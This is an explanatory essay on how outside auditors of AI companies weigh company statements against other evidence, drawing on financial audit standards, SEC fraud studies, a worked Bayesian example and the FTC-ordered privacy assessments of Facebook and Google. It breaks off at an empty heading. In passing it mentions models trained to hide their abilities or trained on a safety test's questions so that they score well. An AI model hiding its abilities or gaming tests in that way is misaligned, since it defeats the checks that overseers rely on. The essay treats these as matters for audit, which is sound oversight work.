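# Reliance on company representations as evidence in AI safety and security audits

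## What company representations are and why auditors use them

In an AI safety or security audit, people outside an AI company (the auditee) check whether the company's claims about the safety and security of its systems are true. Usually they also check whether its practices meet some standard, which may be its own published policy, a law, or what competent firms in the field do. Much of what auditors need to know is in private records or employees' memories, and they often learn it just by asking. A representation is a formal statement of fact that company staff make to the auditor, in writing or in reply to a question. For example, staff may represent that they did not train a model to hide its abilities, or that nobody outside one team can copy its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

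Some writers define "audit" more strictly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "frontier AI auditing" for third-party work with deep and secure access to non-public information. It defines "frontier" systems as those whose performance is at most a year behind the best, and it calls for auditors to examine misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social effects such as addiction. Most outside assessments today do not meet that definition, because most assessors work from public information and public products. These assessors either leave out what they cannot see or rely on what the company tells them.

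### Assertions, corroboration and assurance

Suppose an AI company requires a panel to read each model's safety test results and sign a form before the model goes into use. The company then announces that "every model passed the release review".

If a company makes a claim about its controls in a safety report and hires an auditor to give an opinion on it, the claim is a management assertion, which the audit tests. If the head of safety repeats the claim in a signed letter to the auditor, that statement is a representation, which counts as evidence. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 580* (2018), the Irish edition of the international standard on written representations, defines a written representation as a written statement by management that confirms certain matters or supports other evidence. The definition excludes the accounts, the assertions in them and the books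 behind them. An auditor who overlooks this distinction may treat the company's repetition of a claim as independent support for it.

Corroboration is evidence from a source other than the person or company that made the statement being checked. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its *Auditing Standard 13*, on how auditors respond to risk, lists some ways to corroborate management's explanations of important matters: confirmation by a third party, the work of a specialist whom the auditor employs or hires, or documents from independent sources. A second manager's agreement adds little if both managers learned the fact from the same spreadsheet.

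Auditors also state how strong a conclusion their work supports. For limited assurance, the auditor does deliberately restricted work and reports that nothing came up to suggest the claim is wrong. For reasonable assurance, the auditor does fuller work and reports that the claim is right in all important respects, with high confidence, though not certainty. On the release review, the limited assurance conclusion would read "we found no model that skipped the review", and the reasonable assurance conclusion would read "the models passed the review". An auditor who checked very little could truthfully write the first, so a reader who mistakes it for the second will greatly overestimate what the audit showed.

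### Honest mistakes and deliberate deception

A representation can be false for several reasons. The speaker may be honestly mistaken. For example, the head of safety may not know that a research group started using a model inside the company under an old exemption. The speaker may also deceive the auditor deliberately. A manager who signs without checking falls between these cases, because he is not lying but has no good reason to be confident. A truthful manager can also pass on a subordinate's lie.

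Under ISA 580, auditors who have concerns about management's competence, diligence, integrity or ethical values must work out how those concerns affect the reliability of what management tells them.

The difference between error and deception matters because a deceiver can adapt to the audit. If staff forgot to review one model in ten, an auditor who samples models at random will probably find one they missed. But someone who wants to deceive the auditor can choose which files to hand over, or clean them up first. Evidence that is good for ruling out error can therefore be almost useless for ruling out deception. Researchers quoted in CFO, a magazine for finance executives, say financial auditors must plan their work to get reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement, "whether caused by error or fraud".

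### Five kinds of evidence for one claim

PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the US standard on audit evidence, describes the procedures auditors use and gives general rules for judging the reliability of evidence. Evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is more reliable than evidence only from inside it. Evidence the auditor obtains directly is better than evidence obtained through someone else, and originals are better than copies. A company's own information is more reliable when the company has effective controls over it. The standard does not rank the procedures by strength. The ranking below, from weakest to strongest, comes from applying these rules to the release review, and particular circumstances can change the order.

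The last type of evidence is inquiry. For example, the auditor asks the head of safety whether every model passed, and she says yes. Inquiry takes very little effort and helps the auditor decide where to look next. But the answer is only as reliable as the speaker's knowledge and candour, and she may know only about the models that people brought to her. Under AS 1105, inquiry of company staff alone does not provide enough evidence to conclude that a control works. Written representations also belong in this category, because ISA 580 treats them as similar to responses to inquiries.

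Observation provides slightly better evidence. An auditor who sits in on a meeting of the review panel can see that the panel exists, what it reads and whether anyone objects. PCAOB notes that this evidence covers only the moment of observation, and that people may do the job differently when someone is watching. Seeing the panel work diligently during the audit is therefore poor evidence about a model deployed months earlier.

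To cover last winter, the auditor has to inspect records, including the signed forms, the test results and the minutes. If she starts from the review forms and checks that each matches a real model, she learns that reviews took place, but not that every model was reviewed. To test that, she has to start from a list of the models in use and look for a form for each one. The company also produced the forms itself, so under AS 1105 she must test whether they are accurate and complete, or test the controls that keep them so. Details that sound clerical, such as which version of a document she reads, can be decisive. In some of the American fraud cases that the Journal of Accountancy's *Top 10 Audit Deficiencies* (2001) reviewed, auditors had examined a draft of a sales contract instead of the final one.

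In outside confirmation, the auditor puts the question to someone who does not work for the company. If a contractor ran the hazard tests for the panel, the auditor can write to the contractor and ask which models it tested and what it found. The reply has to come straight to the auditor. The *Journal of Accountancy* article describes cases in which auditors lost most of the value of a confirmation by letting the client mail the requests or by accepting faxed replies without checking them. The company may also forward the contractor's report as an electronic file. PCAOB (2025) sets out a new rule for such files, which applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. The auditor must understand where the file came from and how the company handled it, and must either test whether anyone altered it or test the controls that would prevent alteration. Even a perfect confirmation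 is limited to what the contractor knows, so a contractor that tested nine models cannot confirm whether the company has a tenth.

Re-performance means that the auditor carries out the procedure again herself. She runs the panel's tests on the model and compares the scores with the panel's thresholds, so for the models she tests she does not rely on anyone's account of the results. She needs the same version of the model that the panel saw, the same tests, and the computing power to run them. Re-performance shows whether a model would pass the review today, but dated records are better evidence of whether the panel met and signed before the model went into use.

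An auditor would normally combine several of these and should choose different kinds. Under AS 1105, higher-quality evidence needs less corroboration, but more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality, so additional interviews, for example, cannot replace an inspection.

### The rule for written representations in ISA 580

Financial auditors have long treated written representations from managers as necessary evidence, but never sufficient on their own. This rule is in International Standard on Auditing 580, which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) wrote and national regulators issue with small additions.

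Auditors need these representations because only management can confirm whether it has disclosed everything and what it intends to do. In every audit, managers must state in writing that they have given the auditor all the relevant information and access promised in the engagement terms, and that the accounts include every transaction. According to the application notes in the IAASA text, other evidence cannot replace this statement because an auditor could not conclude that management had handed over everything without asking and being told that it had. The documents an auditor has read cannot show that no others exist. Intentions matter because the right way to value an investment can depend on what management means to do with it, and the auditor may be unable to get enough evidence of that without a written statement from management. AI companies make the same type of claim when they promise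 to hold a model back until certain safeguards are ready.

Under the standard, representations "do not provide sufficient appropriate audit evidence on their own" about anything they deal with. Even reliable representations do not change the nature or extent of the other evidence the auditor must gather. To assess a company's intentions, which are the hardest thing to prove directly, auditors may consider whether the company has carried out its stated plans before, why it chose this course, whether it is able to follow it, and whether anything else they found during the audit contradicts the stated intention.

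There are also rules on form, most of which are meant to make the signer think carefully. Managers with the right responsibilities and knowledge make the statement in a letter to the auditor, dated as close as practicable to the audit report and never after it. Auditors ask for a written statement because managers may consider it more carefully than a spoken one. Managers may add that they speak to the best of their knowledge and belief, and the auditor may in turn ask them to confirm that they made the necessary inquiries. In the Irish text, statements that are critical to the audit should come from those who govern the company, such as its directors, and not just from its executives. Under *ISA (UK and Ireland) 580* (2009), issued by the UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the auditor must ask managers to cover the whole period, even if they joined halfway through the year and say they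 cannot vouch for the earlier months.

What follows when something goes wrong depends on which statement is in trouble.

- If a representation conflicts with other evidence, the auditor carries out further procedures to resolve the conflict. If it stays unresolved, she reconsiders her view of management's competence and honesty, and with it the reliability of everything else management has told her.
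- If management refuses to give a statement she asked for, she discusses it with them, re-evaluates their integrity and considers what the refusal does to her opinion.
- If the missing statement is one of the compulsory ones, on responsibility for the accounts or on full disclosure, she must disclaim an opinion, which means reporting that she can give none. The same follows if she doubts management's integrity so much that she cannot rely on those statements.

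The company's representation that it has provided all relevant material is the one that can invalidate the whole audit if it is false, because every other test depends on the auditors having seen that material.

The core of this rule is stable, with the same central paragraphs in the British and Irish edition of 2009 and the Irish edition of 2018. In August 2026, IAASB (2026) opened a consultation on revised versions of three surrounding standards: ISA 330, on responses to risk, ISA 500, on audit evidence, and ISA 520, on analytical procedures. ISA 580 is not among them, although the package approved in June also contains conforming amendments that follow from the revisions, according to IAASB's *Latest On Our Projects* (2026). Comments on the IAASB's *Proposed International Standard on Auditing 500 (Revised)* (2026) close on 15 December 2026, and the IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027*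 (2026) schedules the final standards for the fourth quarter of 2027.

ISA 580 applies to audits of financial statements. AI auditors can borrow its reasoning, but they work outside the institutions that enforce the standard. Brundage and colleagues describe as nascent the standards for how AI companies should work with outside assessors, and companies that give assessors access usually do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Under such a contract, whether a company faces any consequence for refusing to answer a question depends largely on what the assessor is allowed to publish.

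### Over-reliance in the SEC fraud cases

Auditors do not always follow the rule against resting their conclusions on management's word. The best record of what happens when they don't comes from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which can sanction both auditors and companies when accounts turn out to be fraudulent. In *An Analysis of Alleged Auditor Deficiencies in SEC Fraud Investigations: 1998–2010* (2013), Mark Beasley, Joseph Carcello, Dana Hermanson and Terry Neal found 87 instances in which the SEC sanctioned auditors over fraud at publicly traded companies. Six of these involved bogus audits, in which the auditor had prepared the accounts himself or done no meaningful checking, leaving 81 real audits to analyse.

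In 54% of the 81 cases, or about 44, the SEC alleged that the auditor had failed to obtain adequate evidence related to management representations. Accounting Today's *Study Examines Role of Auditors in Financial Fraud* lists the other common failings as insufficient evidence overall (73% of cases), lack of due professional care (67%), too little scepticism (60%) and an inappropriate audit opinion (47%). The SEC cited all of the top three in 42 cases. The pattern was much the same for large national firms and small ones. CFO gives the example of some auditors who relied on management's inventory reports without testing whether the reports were reliable.

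An earlier study by three of the same researchers, covering 45 cases from 1987 to 1997, found something similar. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the SEC alleged in 40% of these cases that auditors had relied too much on inquiry. The auditors had allegedly either failed to corroborate management's explanations or, more strikingly, accepted explanations that contradicted evidence already in their own files.

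The 54% figure covers only audits that had already gone badly enough to draw a sanction, so it doesn't show how often auditors in general trust too much. Such cases are rare, with 87 instances in thirteen years, while about 9,500 companies file accounts with the SEC each year. The SEC's findings are allegations, and the companies were mostly small, with median revenues and assets under $40 million. The Center for Audit Quality, a body of the auditing profession, commissioned the work and had an interest in pointing out how rare such cases are. Some of the failures also involved more than naivety. Of the 81 cases, the forensic accounting firm Fulcrum (2013) counts 24 in which the SEC alleged that the auditors themselves had broken anti-fraud law, and 57 of negligent work.

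The figures support a narrower claim, that uncorroborated statements by management played a part in most of the cases where the SEC investigated how fraud got past an auditor. This happened even though auditors were licensed, had a written rule against relying on such statements alone, and faced a regulator that could punish them. Only 11 of the 87 instances date from the years after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the rules. That may mean auditing improved, though the researchers warned that sanctions arrive years after the conduct. In October 2022, the SEC's *The Auditor’s Responsibility for Fraud Detection* described PCAOB inspections as still finding weak professional scepticism about fraud.

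### Why AI auditors depend on statements

AI auditors often rely on company statements even though these statements are weak evidence. They do so partly for practical reasons, which more money or better contracts could change.

The first reason auditors use company representations is limited access. An assessor who can only send prompts to a model and read its replies cannot inspect review forms, training records or security logs. Companies that grant more access negotiate the terms case by case, and Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. An auditor can ask the company about what she is not permitted to see, and the answer will be a representation.

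Deadlines also encourage auditors to rely on representations. An assessor who receives a model shortly before release can ask the company a question in an afternoon, but testing the answer might take a month. Checks also have to be repeated, because AI systems change so quickly that, in the view of Brundage and colleagues, a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Financial auditing offers some evidence of the effects of time pressure. According to the *Journal of Accountancy* article, auditors in many fraud cases had noticed a problem and chosen not to pursue it, perhaps because they feared overrunning the budget or missing the client's deadline. In an experiment, Troy Hyatt and Mark Taylor asked audit supervisors to consider a hypothetical employee who had signed off on a step he never did. The supervisors were less willing to report him when the time budget was tight, according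 to a research digest published with Martin (2013) in *Report of the President*, a newsletter of American accounting academics.

Auditors rely on company representations partly because of cost. Repeating a safety test takes specialist staff and computing time, and repeating a large training run would cost roughly as much as the original, so nobody will do it to check one sentence in a report. Fulcrum wondered whether small audit budgets, rather than clients' power over their auditors, lay behind many of the SEC cases, given how small the companies were. That is a guess, but asking the company is the cheapest audit procedure, so auditors with small budgets do more of it.

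Trade secrets also limit what auditors can see. Training methods and security arrangements are valuable to competitors and thieves, and Brundage and colleagues accept that many such details should stay confidential. They suggest showing material to part of the audit team on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement, or having an AI system summarise documents too sensitive to share. But if the company runs the summariser and chooses what goes into it, the auditor is still relying indirectly on the company's word.

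Auditors also depend on company representations because some facts about training leave no trace in the finished model that anyone knows how to read. Better contracts would help less with this. Suppose a company states that its staff never trained a model on the questions of a well-known safety test, and the model scores well on that test. The score is equally consistent with a model that has the qualities the test is meant to measure and with one that learned the answers. Two different training histories can produce models that behave alike on every test an auditor has time to run. To tell them apart, the auditor needs data records, code and logs from training or, failing that, an account from someone who was there.

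Claims that something did not happen are even harder to check. The release-review claim is one of these, since it amounts to "No model went into use without a review." Signed forms can't prove it, however many there are, because a single unreviewed model would refute it. The same problem applies to "nobody outside the team copied the weights" and "we have told you about every incident". To check a negative claim, the auditor needs a record of everything that did happen and some reason to think the record is complete. Otherwise she has only the company's statement, much like a financial auditor who asks whether she has seen all the documents. Even a company that shares generously therefore leaves its auditors with something to take on trust, which is why Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels grade audits partly by how much auditors must take on trust.

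### An illustration in numbers

A small calculation with invented numbers helps show how much a representation should change an auditor's opinion. It uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief given evidence.

Before asking anything, the auditor is 80% confident that every model passed the release review. She then asks the company. If the claim is true, the company would almost certainly affirm it, say 99% of the time. If it is false, the company would still affirm it 60% of the time, sometimes because nobody there knows better and sometimes because somebody does. The company affirms the claim. Her new confidence is

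(0.80 × 0.99) / (0.80 × 0.99 + 0.20 × 0.60) = 0.792 / 0.912 ≈ 0.87

The statement raises her confidence from 80% to about 87%. The size of the gain depends on the ratio between the 99% chance that the company would affirm a true claim and the 60% chance that it would affirm a false one. The gain is small because the company would probably have said the same thing either way. If the chance of a false affirmation had been only 10%, perhaps because managers checked carefully and faced serious penalties for lying, the same statement would have raised her confidence to nearly 98%. If the company had been 99% likely to affirm the claim whether or not it was true, her confidence would have stayed at 80%.

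Next she draws thirty models at random and inspects their review records. Assume that if the review process is failing, each record has a 10% chance of showing a fault, and that if the claim is true no record shows one. All thirty are clean. A failing process would produce thirty clean records with probability 0.9 multiplied by itself thirty times, or about 4%. So

0.868 / (0.868 + 0.132 × 0.042) ≈ 0.99

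and she is now about 99% confident. The records did nearly all of the work. If she had skipped the question and gone straight to the sample, she would have reached 99% from her original 80% as well.

The figure depends on who chose the records. Suppose the company chose them and knew which ones had faults. With two hundred models and a fault in one record out of ten, it would have 180 clean records from which to pick thirty. The auditor would then see thirty clean records whether the process was sound or failing, so she would learn nothing from them. Her confidence would return to 87%, its level after the company's statement.

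| What the auditor learns | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | | 80% |
| The company affirms the claim | 99% | 60% | 87% |
| The company declines to affirm it | 1% | 40% | 9% |
| It affirms, and 30 random records are clean | 100% | 4% | 99% |
| It affirms, and 30 records it picked to be clean are clean | 100% | 100% | 87% |
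| It affirms, and there is an even chance that a company with something to hide picked the 30 clean records | 100% | 52% | 93% |

*Illustration only. In the last three rows the two chances refer to the clean records, after the company has affirmed the claim.*

The last row is the realistic case, in which the auditor doesn't know whether anyone steered the selection. She ends at about 93%, and even a thousand clean records would leave her there, because her remaining doubt is about how the records were selected. Under a similar rule in AS 1105, auditors who deliberately pick particular items, such as the largest or the most suspicious, may not project the results onto the whole population. If that limit applies to items an auditor selects for good reasons, it applies even more strongly to items the auditee selects.

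In the third row, a company's refusal to sign lowers the auditor's confidence in its claim from 80% to about 9%, a far larger change than a signed statement produces. Refusal is more informative because a company whose claim is true has little reason to withhold the statement. Auditors therefore have good reason to demand written representations, as ISA 580 requires, even though they expect to learn little from getting them.

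Even a random sample can miss rare failures and models left off the company's list. A 10% failure rate is easy to catch, but if the process failed for only one model in a hundred, thirty clean records would raise the auditor's confidence from 87% to just 90%, and she would need more than three hundred to reach 99%. A single exception would disprove the claim that every model passed, and that exception may be the dangerous model. The thirty records also came from a list the company supplied, so a model missing from it could not have been sampled. The auditor can compare the list with records compiled for another purpose, such as server logs or customer bills. Under AS 1105, a financial auditor would have to test the list's completeness before relying on it. Without such a check, the AI auditor's 99% confidence applies only to the models on the list, and for any others she is relying on a manager's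 signed statement.

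## Privacy assessments of Facebook and Google under US consent orders

Facebook and Google had more influence over the outside assessments of their privacy practices than the company in the release-review example, which supplied the list of models from which the auditor drew her sample. They wrote the claims that the assessor would test and chose the controls meant to make those claims true. The assessor, the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), gave both companies favourable reports covering periods in which serious privacy failures came to light. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency that had ordered the assessments, later barred Facebook's assessor from relying mainly on management's word.

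### What the FTC ordered and what its officials promised

In 2011 Google and Facebook each settled with the FTC by signing a consent agreement, in which a company accepts binding obligations to avoid litigation. Facebook's became a final order in 2012. Each company had to run a "comprehensive privacy program" and hire an independent professional to assess it every two years for 20 years. Facebook also had to obtain an initial assessment of the first 180 days. The assessor had to use "procedures and standards generally accepted in the profession", but the order did not name a standard, which left the choice largely to the company.

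FTC officials made the assessments sound thorough. David Vladeck, then head of consumer protection at the agency, said auditors would check that the companies were "actually meeting the commitments laid out in their privacy policy". His colleague Jim Kohm thought an audit might take six months and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and said the FTC did not want an auditor who would "just rubber stamp" a company's procedures. In 2012 the FTC told the campaign group Human Rights First that the assessor would have to certify that Facebook's controls had adequately protected users' information, and that the assessments would help the agency monitor Facebook's relationship with its service providers. In *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (2018), Megan Gray, a fellow at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, compared these statements with the reports that followed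 and found that the two "could not be more starkly different".

### How PwC assessed Facebook

When Facebook (2013) sent the FTC the first report, covering the 180 days to 11 February 2013, it said that thirteen PwC staff had spent fifteen weeks at its headquarters and held more than 65 meetings, so the difference was not due to a lack of effort.

The assessment began with a two-page statement headed "Management's Assertion", bearing the names of two Facebook lawyers. In it, management represented that Facebook had a comprehensive privacy program and that its controls worked well enough to give reasonable assurance of protecting users' information. It then listed nine narrower assertions, which Facebook called its "company specific criteria". Some were easy to satisfy, such as Assertion A, that Facebook had made one or more employees responsible for the program. In Assertion G, which was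 more ambitious, management claimed that Facebook disclosed personal information to outside developers only for purposes it had told users about, and with their "implicit or explicit consent".

Facebook then listed the controls that supported each assertion. Facebook (2015) told the FTC in a letter that there were 61 controls by 2015. PwC tested the controls by inquiry, observation, and inspection or examination. Inquiry and observation are the two weakest types of evidence in the ranking given earlier. PwC's summary of its method does not mention outside confirmation or re-performance. PwC gave its opinion that the controls had been effective throughout the period, "based upon the Facebook Privacy Program set forth in Management's Assertion".

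"Based upon" is better read as identifying the criteria PwC used than as an admission that PwC simply accepted Facebook's claims, because PwC also stated that it had examined evidence "on a test basis". This was an attestation engagement, in which an accountant gives an opinion on a company's assertion measured against stated criteria, and Facebook had written the criteria. PwC could find that a listed control was not working, but it was much less likely to report that a necessary control was missing from the list.

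It is difficult to judge how hard PwC tested the listed controls, because the FTC blacked out the tests and results, which fill pages 21 to 76 of the 79-page report, before releasing it. A reader cannot tell whether PwC checked a particular control by reading system logs or by asking the employee in charge of it. MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* (2019) explains that under the accountants' standards an assessor needs only a "reasonable basis" for a conclusion, so written policies often count as evidence. A congressional staffer told MLex that assessors would check whether new employees had to take privacy training, but not whether those employees then followed the rules.

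PwC (2015) and PwC (2017) used the same three procedures for the next two two-year periods and again reached favourable conclusions. After each report, the FTC wrote to Facebook about the companies Facebook had bought. In 2015 it wanted PwC to "verify in detail" how the assessment had covered each one. PwC addressed its answer to Facebook, "our client", and explained that it had left out affiliates that operated independently, except where they used Facebook's own privacy controls. In 2017 PwC replied with a short letter saying it had read Facebook's explanation, found it consistent with the controls described in the report, and tested those controls.

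### The device-maker exception

In 2013, PwC did challenge Facebook on one important point, the access to users' data that Facebook gave phone and device makers so that they could offer Facebook on their products. Facebook had seven such partners at the time and dozens later, according to TheWrap's *Facebook Failed to Monitor How Device Makers Accessed User Data*. PwC tested two of the partnerships, those with Microsoft and BlackBerry maker Research in Motion, as Engadget's *Facebook didn't check how phone makers handled the user data it shared* (2018) reports.

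Before they got access, device makers had to go through a certification process in which they made claims to Facebook about their own conduct. PwC looked for signs that Facebook had checked these claims and found only "limited evidence" that it had monitored whether the makers followed its data policies. PwC warned that the lack of monitoring made it harder to detect badly implemented privacy settings in the makers' applications.

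Facebook had relied on its partners' representations, and PwC rightly asked what Facebook had done to corroborate them. But PwC still gave a favourable overall opinion despite the exception, and Facebook's response shows how a company can clear an exception without fixing the problem. MLex reports that for the next two assessments, Facebook replaced the control, which had required device makers to validate their compliance, with one that required them only to agree to its data use policy. A device maker could satisfy the new control by accepting the policy and then ignoring it. PwC tested this control and listed no exceptions.

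The public learned of PwC's warning about device makers in 2018 from a letter Facebook had sent to Senator Ron Wyden, because the FTC's public version of the 2013 report omitted the passage. Facebook told TheWrap that it had "subsequently" addressed PwC's concern. According to Gizmodo, a Wyden aide familiar with the disclosure told the *New York Times* that the documents contained no evidence that Facebook had done so. The FTC had received the warning in 2013. Facebook argued that device makers counted as "service providers" under the consent agreement, so the warning concerned the type of relationship that the FTC had said the assessments would help it monitor.

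### Cambridge Analytica and the 2017 opinion

PwC's third report, dated 12 April 2017, covers the two years to 11 February 2017. It concludes that Facebook's privacy controls gave reasonable assurance of protecting users' information throughout that time. The Star's *PwC had cleared Facebook's privacy practices in leak period* (2018) reports that Cambridge Analytica, a political data consultancy, gained access to the personal data of millions of Facebook users during the same period. Cambridge Analytica had bought the data from Aleksandr Kogan, a university researcher. Facebook later put the number of people affected at up to 87 million. If some of the data changed hands before February 2015, PwC's second report missed it too.

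Facebook told senators that it learned in December 2015 that Kogan had breached its policies, Gizmodo reports. That was ten months into the period PwC was assessing and sixteen months before PwC signed its report. It is unclear from the released report whether Facebook told PwC about the breach. According to the Daily Herald, the report is so heavily redacted that it obscures what PwC studied and how Facebook responded.

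Facebook's own description of its controls in 2013 helps explain how data could leave in this way without a control failing. Developers had to accept Facebook's policies, which restricted the sharing of user data. Facebook said it had monitoring controls to detect serious misuse, and it gave two examples: user complaints, and checks for applications without a working link to a privacy policy. Neither was likely to detect a private sale of data, because users would not know about the sale and the developer could still maintain a working link. Facebook also had a contractual right to audit developers. In a *Guardian* interview that Gray cites, a former employee said he had tried and failed in 2011 and 2012 to persuade senior executives to use it.

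### Google's seven points

PwC's first assessment of Google, in 2012, was less thorough than its work at Facebook, as far as the released copy shows. Gray reduces it to seven points: Google has a written privacy program, employees who work on it, a process for assessing privacy risks, procedures for dealing with those risks, some monitoring of whether the program works, contracts with third parties capable of protecting privacy, and a practice of adjusting the program when its business changes. To confirm such points, PwC needed only to find some evidence that each element existed, such as a published privacy policy, training for some employees, or a form that managers fill in when an issue arises.

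The public version of the Google assessment is 22 pages long. Google had about 30,000 employees, and the assessment covers search, email, YouTube and everything else the company did. It sorts all user data into three categories. A later assessment mentions Google's purchase of Motorola but excludes Motorola's compliance for more than a year after the deal.

Less than a year after Google signed its agreement, the FTC sued the company for breaking it. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that Google was bypassing privacy settings in Apple's Safari browser. PwC's report covered the period the FTC was investigating, but its public version does not mention Safari. It states that Google "has implemented and maintains a comprehensive Privacy Program". That statement could be true, since a company can have a program with all seven features and still bypass a browser's privacy settings.

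### Weak evidence or narrow scope

Auditors' excessive trust in management, which critics often blame, only partly explains these failures. A useful test is whether PwC would have found the problem if it had gathered perfect evidence, independent of company statements, for each control the company listed. If so, reliance on those statements was to blame. If PwC would still have given a clean report, the fault lay in what the assessment covered.

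Most of the known failures arose from what the assessments covered rather than from the quality of the evidence. Even perfect evidence on Facebook's revised device-maker control would have shown only that its file of agreements was complete. PwC's assessment of Facebook also excluded independent affiliates. The seven points in Google's assessment did not cover whether the company's tracking respected users' browser settings.

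The Cambridge Analytica case is harder to classify because Assertion G, in its 2013 wording, covers what Facebook discloses to developers but not what developers do with the data afterwards. Even a complete check of the assertion could therefore have missed Kogan's sale. An assessor who had traced a sample of data to developers and asked what they did with it would have had a better chance of finding the sale, but none of the nine assertions called for that.

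Reliance on Facebook's representations may have mattered after December 2015, when Facebook knew about the breach. If PwC asked about known breaches and accepted a reassuring answer, it relied too much on a representation. If it never asked, it neglected the easiest procedure available. If Facebook told PwC and PwC judged the matter outside its criteria, the scope of the assessment was again at fault. The public record does not show which happened, so it does not support the common claim that PwC missed Cambridge Analytica because it believed Facebook.

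### Gray's circularity argument

Gray traces both problems to the choice of method. The companies chose attestation, in which management picks the criteria and the assessor measures the company against them and certifies the result. In Gray's parody of the process, management asserts that it has a reasonable privacy program, and the assessor certifies that it has one on the basis of that assertion. She also quotes a security expert who compares such certificates to a high jump in which the athlete designs the bar, documents its height and then clears it.

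The parody is unfair to PwC in one respect, because the firm did test controls and in 2013 reported that one fell short. However, nobody independent had decided how demanding the standard for those controls should be.

Some of Gray's supporting claims are also too strong. She writes that the two companies' checklists "bear no resemblance" to the Generally Accepted Privacy Principles, a detailed framework from the accounting profession. But Facebook's nine assertions follow most of that framework's ten headings, including notice, consent, retention, security and monitoring. The detail under those headings seems to be missing. As far as Gray could tell from the redacted copies, nobody had mapped where users' data went or tested whether users understood what they were agreeing to.

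Her most important point concerns honest companies. She observes that FTC privacy cases usually come from problems a company overlooked or did not adequately disclose, and seldom from deliberate wrongdoing. A company that has overlooked a risk will not write a control for it, so an assessor who checks only the controls the company lists will overlook it too. Similarly, an auditor who checked an AI company only against the company's own safety policy would miss any danger the policy left out, even after verifying every sentence.

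Gray argues that an attestation with a sensible scope and sufficiently detailed criteria "will look very much like an audit". The FTC could have insisted on both or sent the reports back.

### The defence of the assessors

PwC's defenders can reply that it did what the order required, which was to give an opinion on Facebook's controls under ordinary professional standards. PwC stated plainly that it was not judging whether Facebook complied with privacy law. Its work did include controls on the device-maker partnerships, as a Facebook spokesperson pointed out when asked about them. On this view, the FTC wrote a weak order and then neglected it. EPIC (2018), the privacy group whose records requests made the PwC reports public, told a Senate committee that the FTC could have prevented both the Cambridge Analytica breach and the device-maker disclosures by enforcing the order. Vladeck conceded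 part of this in 2019, telling MLex, "Now that we know what we know, we probably would write them differently."

The defence is convincing on scope, but the order also required the assessor to explain how the controls suited Facebook's size, its activities and the sensitivity of its data. PwC repeated those phrases and added that Facebook's management had developed its criteria on that basis. This is a small passage, but it shows PwC relying on management's reasoning for a question that the order required it to answer independently.

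The FTC eventually criticized the work too. In October 2019 its chairman, Joe Simons, wrote to a senator that the agency had "effectively removed assessors, in this case and others", by declining to re-approve those who had been "insufficiently rigorous". The letter concerned Facebook but did not name the assessor, which Communications Daily's *FTC Removed Facebook's Pre-Cambridge Analytica Privacy Auditor* (2019) identified as PwC from earlier documents.

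### The bar on relying primarily on management

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the 2012 order. A federal judge approved the settlement on 23 April 2020, according to the FTC (2020), and the agency issued a new order four days later.

The new order changed the evidence an assessor may use. The assessor must do its own fact-gathering, sampling and testing, and its assessments "must not rely primarily on assertions or attestations by Facebook management", according to the FTC's announcement as reposted by OfferVault. Protiviti, the consulting firm that took over as assessor, cites this rule, Part VIII.G of the order, in its first report.

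The word "primarily" lets the assessor use judgement. Protiviti could still interview staff and collect written statements, as any auditor must. Read literally, the rule applies to the assessment as a whole, so an assessor could test most controls thoroughly and still base one conclusion on an interview alone. ISA 580 is stricter here, because its rule against relying on representations alone applies to each matter separately.

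Other changes in the order let the FTC approve or remove the assessor, require the assessor to report every quarter to a privacy committee of Facebook's board, and bar Facebook from making any misrepresentation to the assessor. Mark Zuckerberg and the company's compliance officers must each certify compliance to the FTC, and the FTC (2019) warned that a false certification would expose them personally to civil and criminal penalties. As in the earlier calculation, such penalties make management's statements stronger evidence.

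The order also covers WhatsApp and Instagram and requires a privacy review of every new or changed product. It requires the assessor to identify "gaps or weaknesses" in the program, which means looking for what is missing as well as testing what is there.

### What Protiviti found

Protiviti's first assessment was 230 pages long and covered the six months to 22 April 2021. According to *Facebook's 'comprehensive' privacy improvements after US FTC order had 'gaps and weaknesses'* (Swift, 2021), the firm reported that it had not relied on management's assertions and had used principles from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government body, as its criteria. Facebook therefore no longer supplied the criteria, which may have mattered as much as the bar on relying on its assertions.

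Protiviti found that Facebook had made substantial investments and that the program's foundations were in place, with a structure that was "logical and appropriately comprehensive". But it concluded from the gaps it had noted that "substantial additional work is required", and it thought Facebook had moved too slowly in some areas. Protti (2021), Facebook's chief privacy officer for products, summarised the main recommendations in *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment*: Facebook should strengthen the central privacy team's oversight of the rest of the company, document compliance more consistently, and use more technology in its safeguards. He accepted the recommendations and called them normal for a young program of such complexity.

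Protiviti also found that Facebook had set up processes to make sure users had consented before the company created or used facial recognition templates. MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance* reports that Protiviti found new protocols to stop Facebook from using phone numbers given for account security to target advertising. These conclusions about particular uses of data are closer to what Vladeck had promised in 2012 than is the finding that Facebook had designated someone to run a privacy program.

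Facebook and the FTC redacted the specific gaps from the report before releasing it. Swift attributes the redactions to a 2019 Supreme Court decision that largely requires the agency to accept a company's own view of what is confidential. The public therefore has very little with which to check Protiviti's statement that it did not rely primarily on Facebook's assertions.

Protiviti was more critical than PwC, but the order's restriction on relying on company assertions may not be the reason. The order also changed the assessor, the criteria, the instructions and the FTC's power over the appointment. In addition, Protiviti was examining a program that Facebook had just rebuilt, and gaps were to be expected after only six months.

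### The 2023 action against Meta

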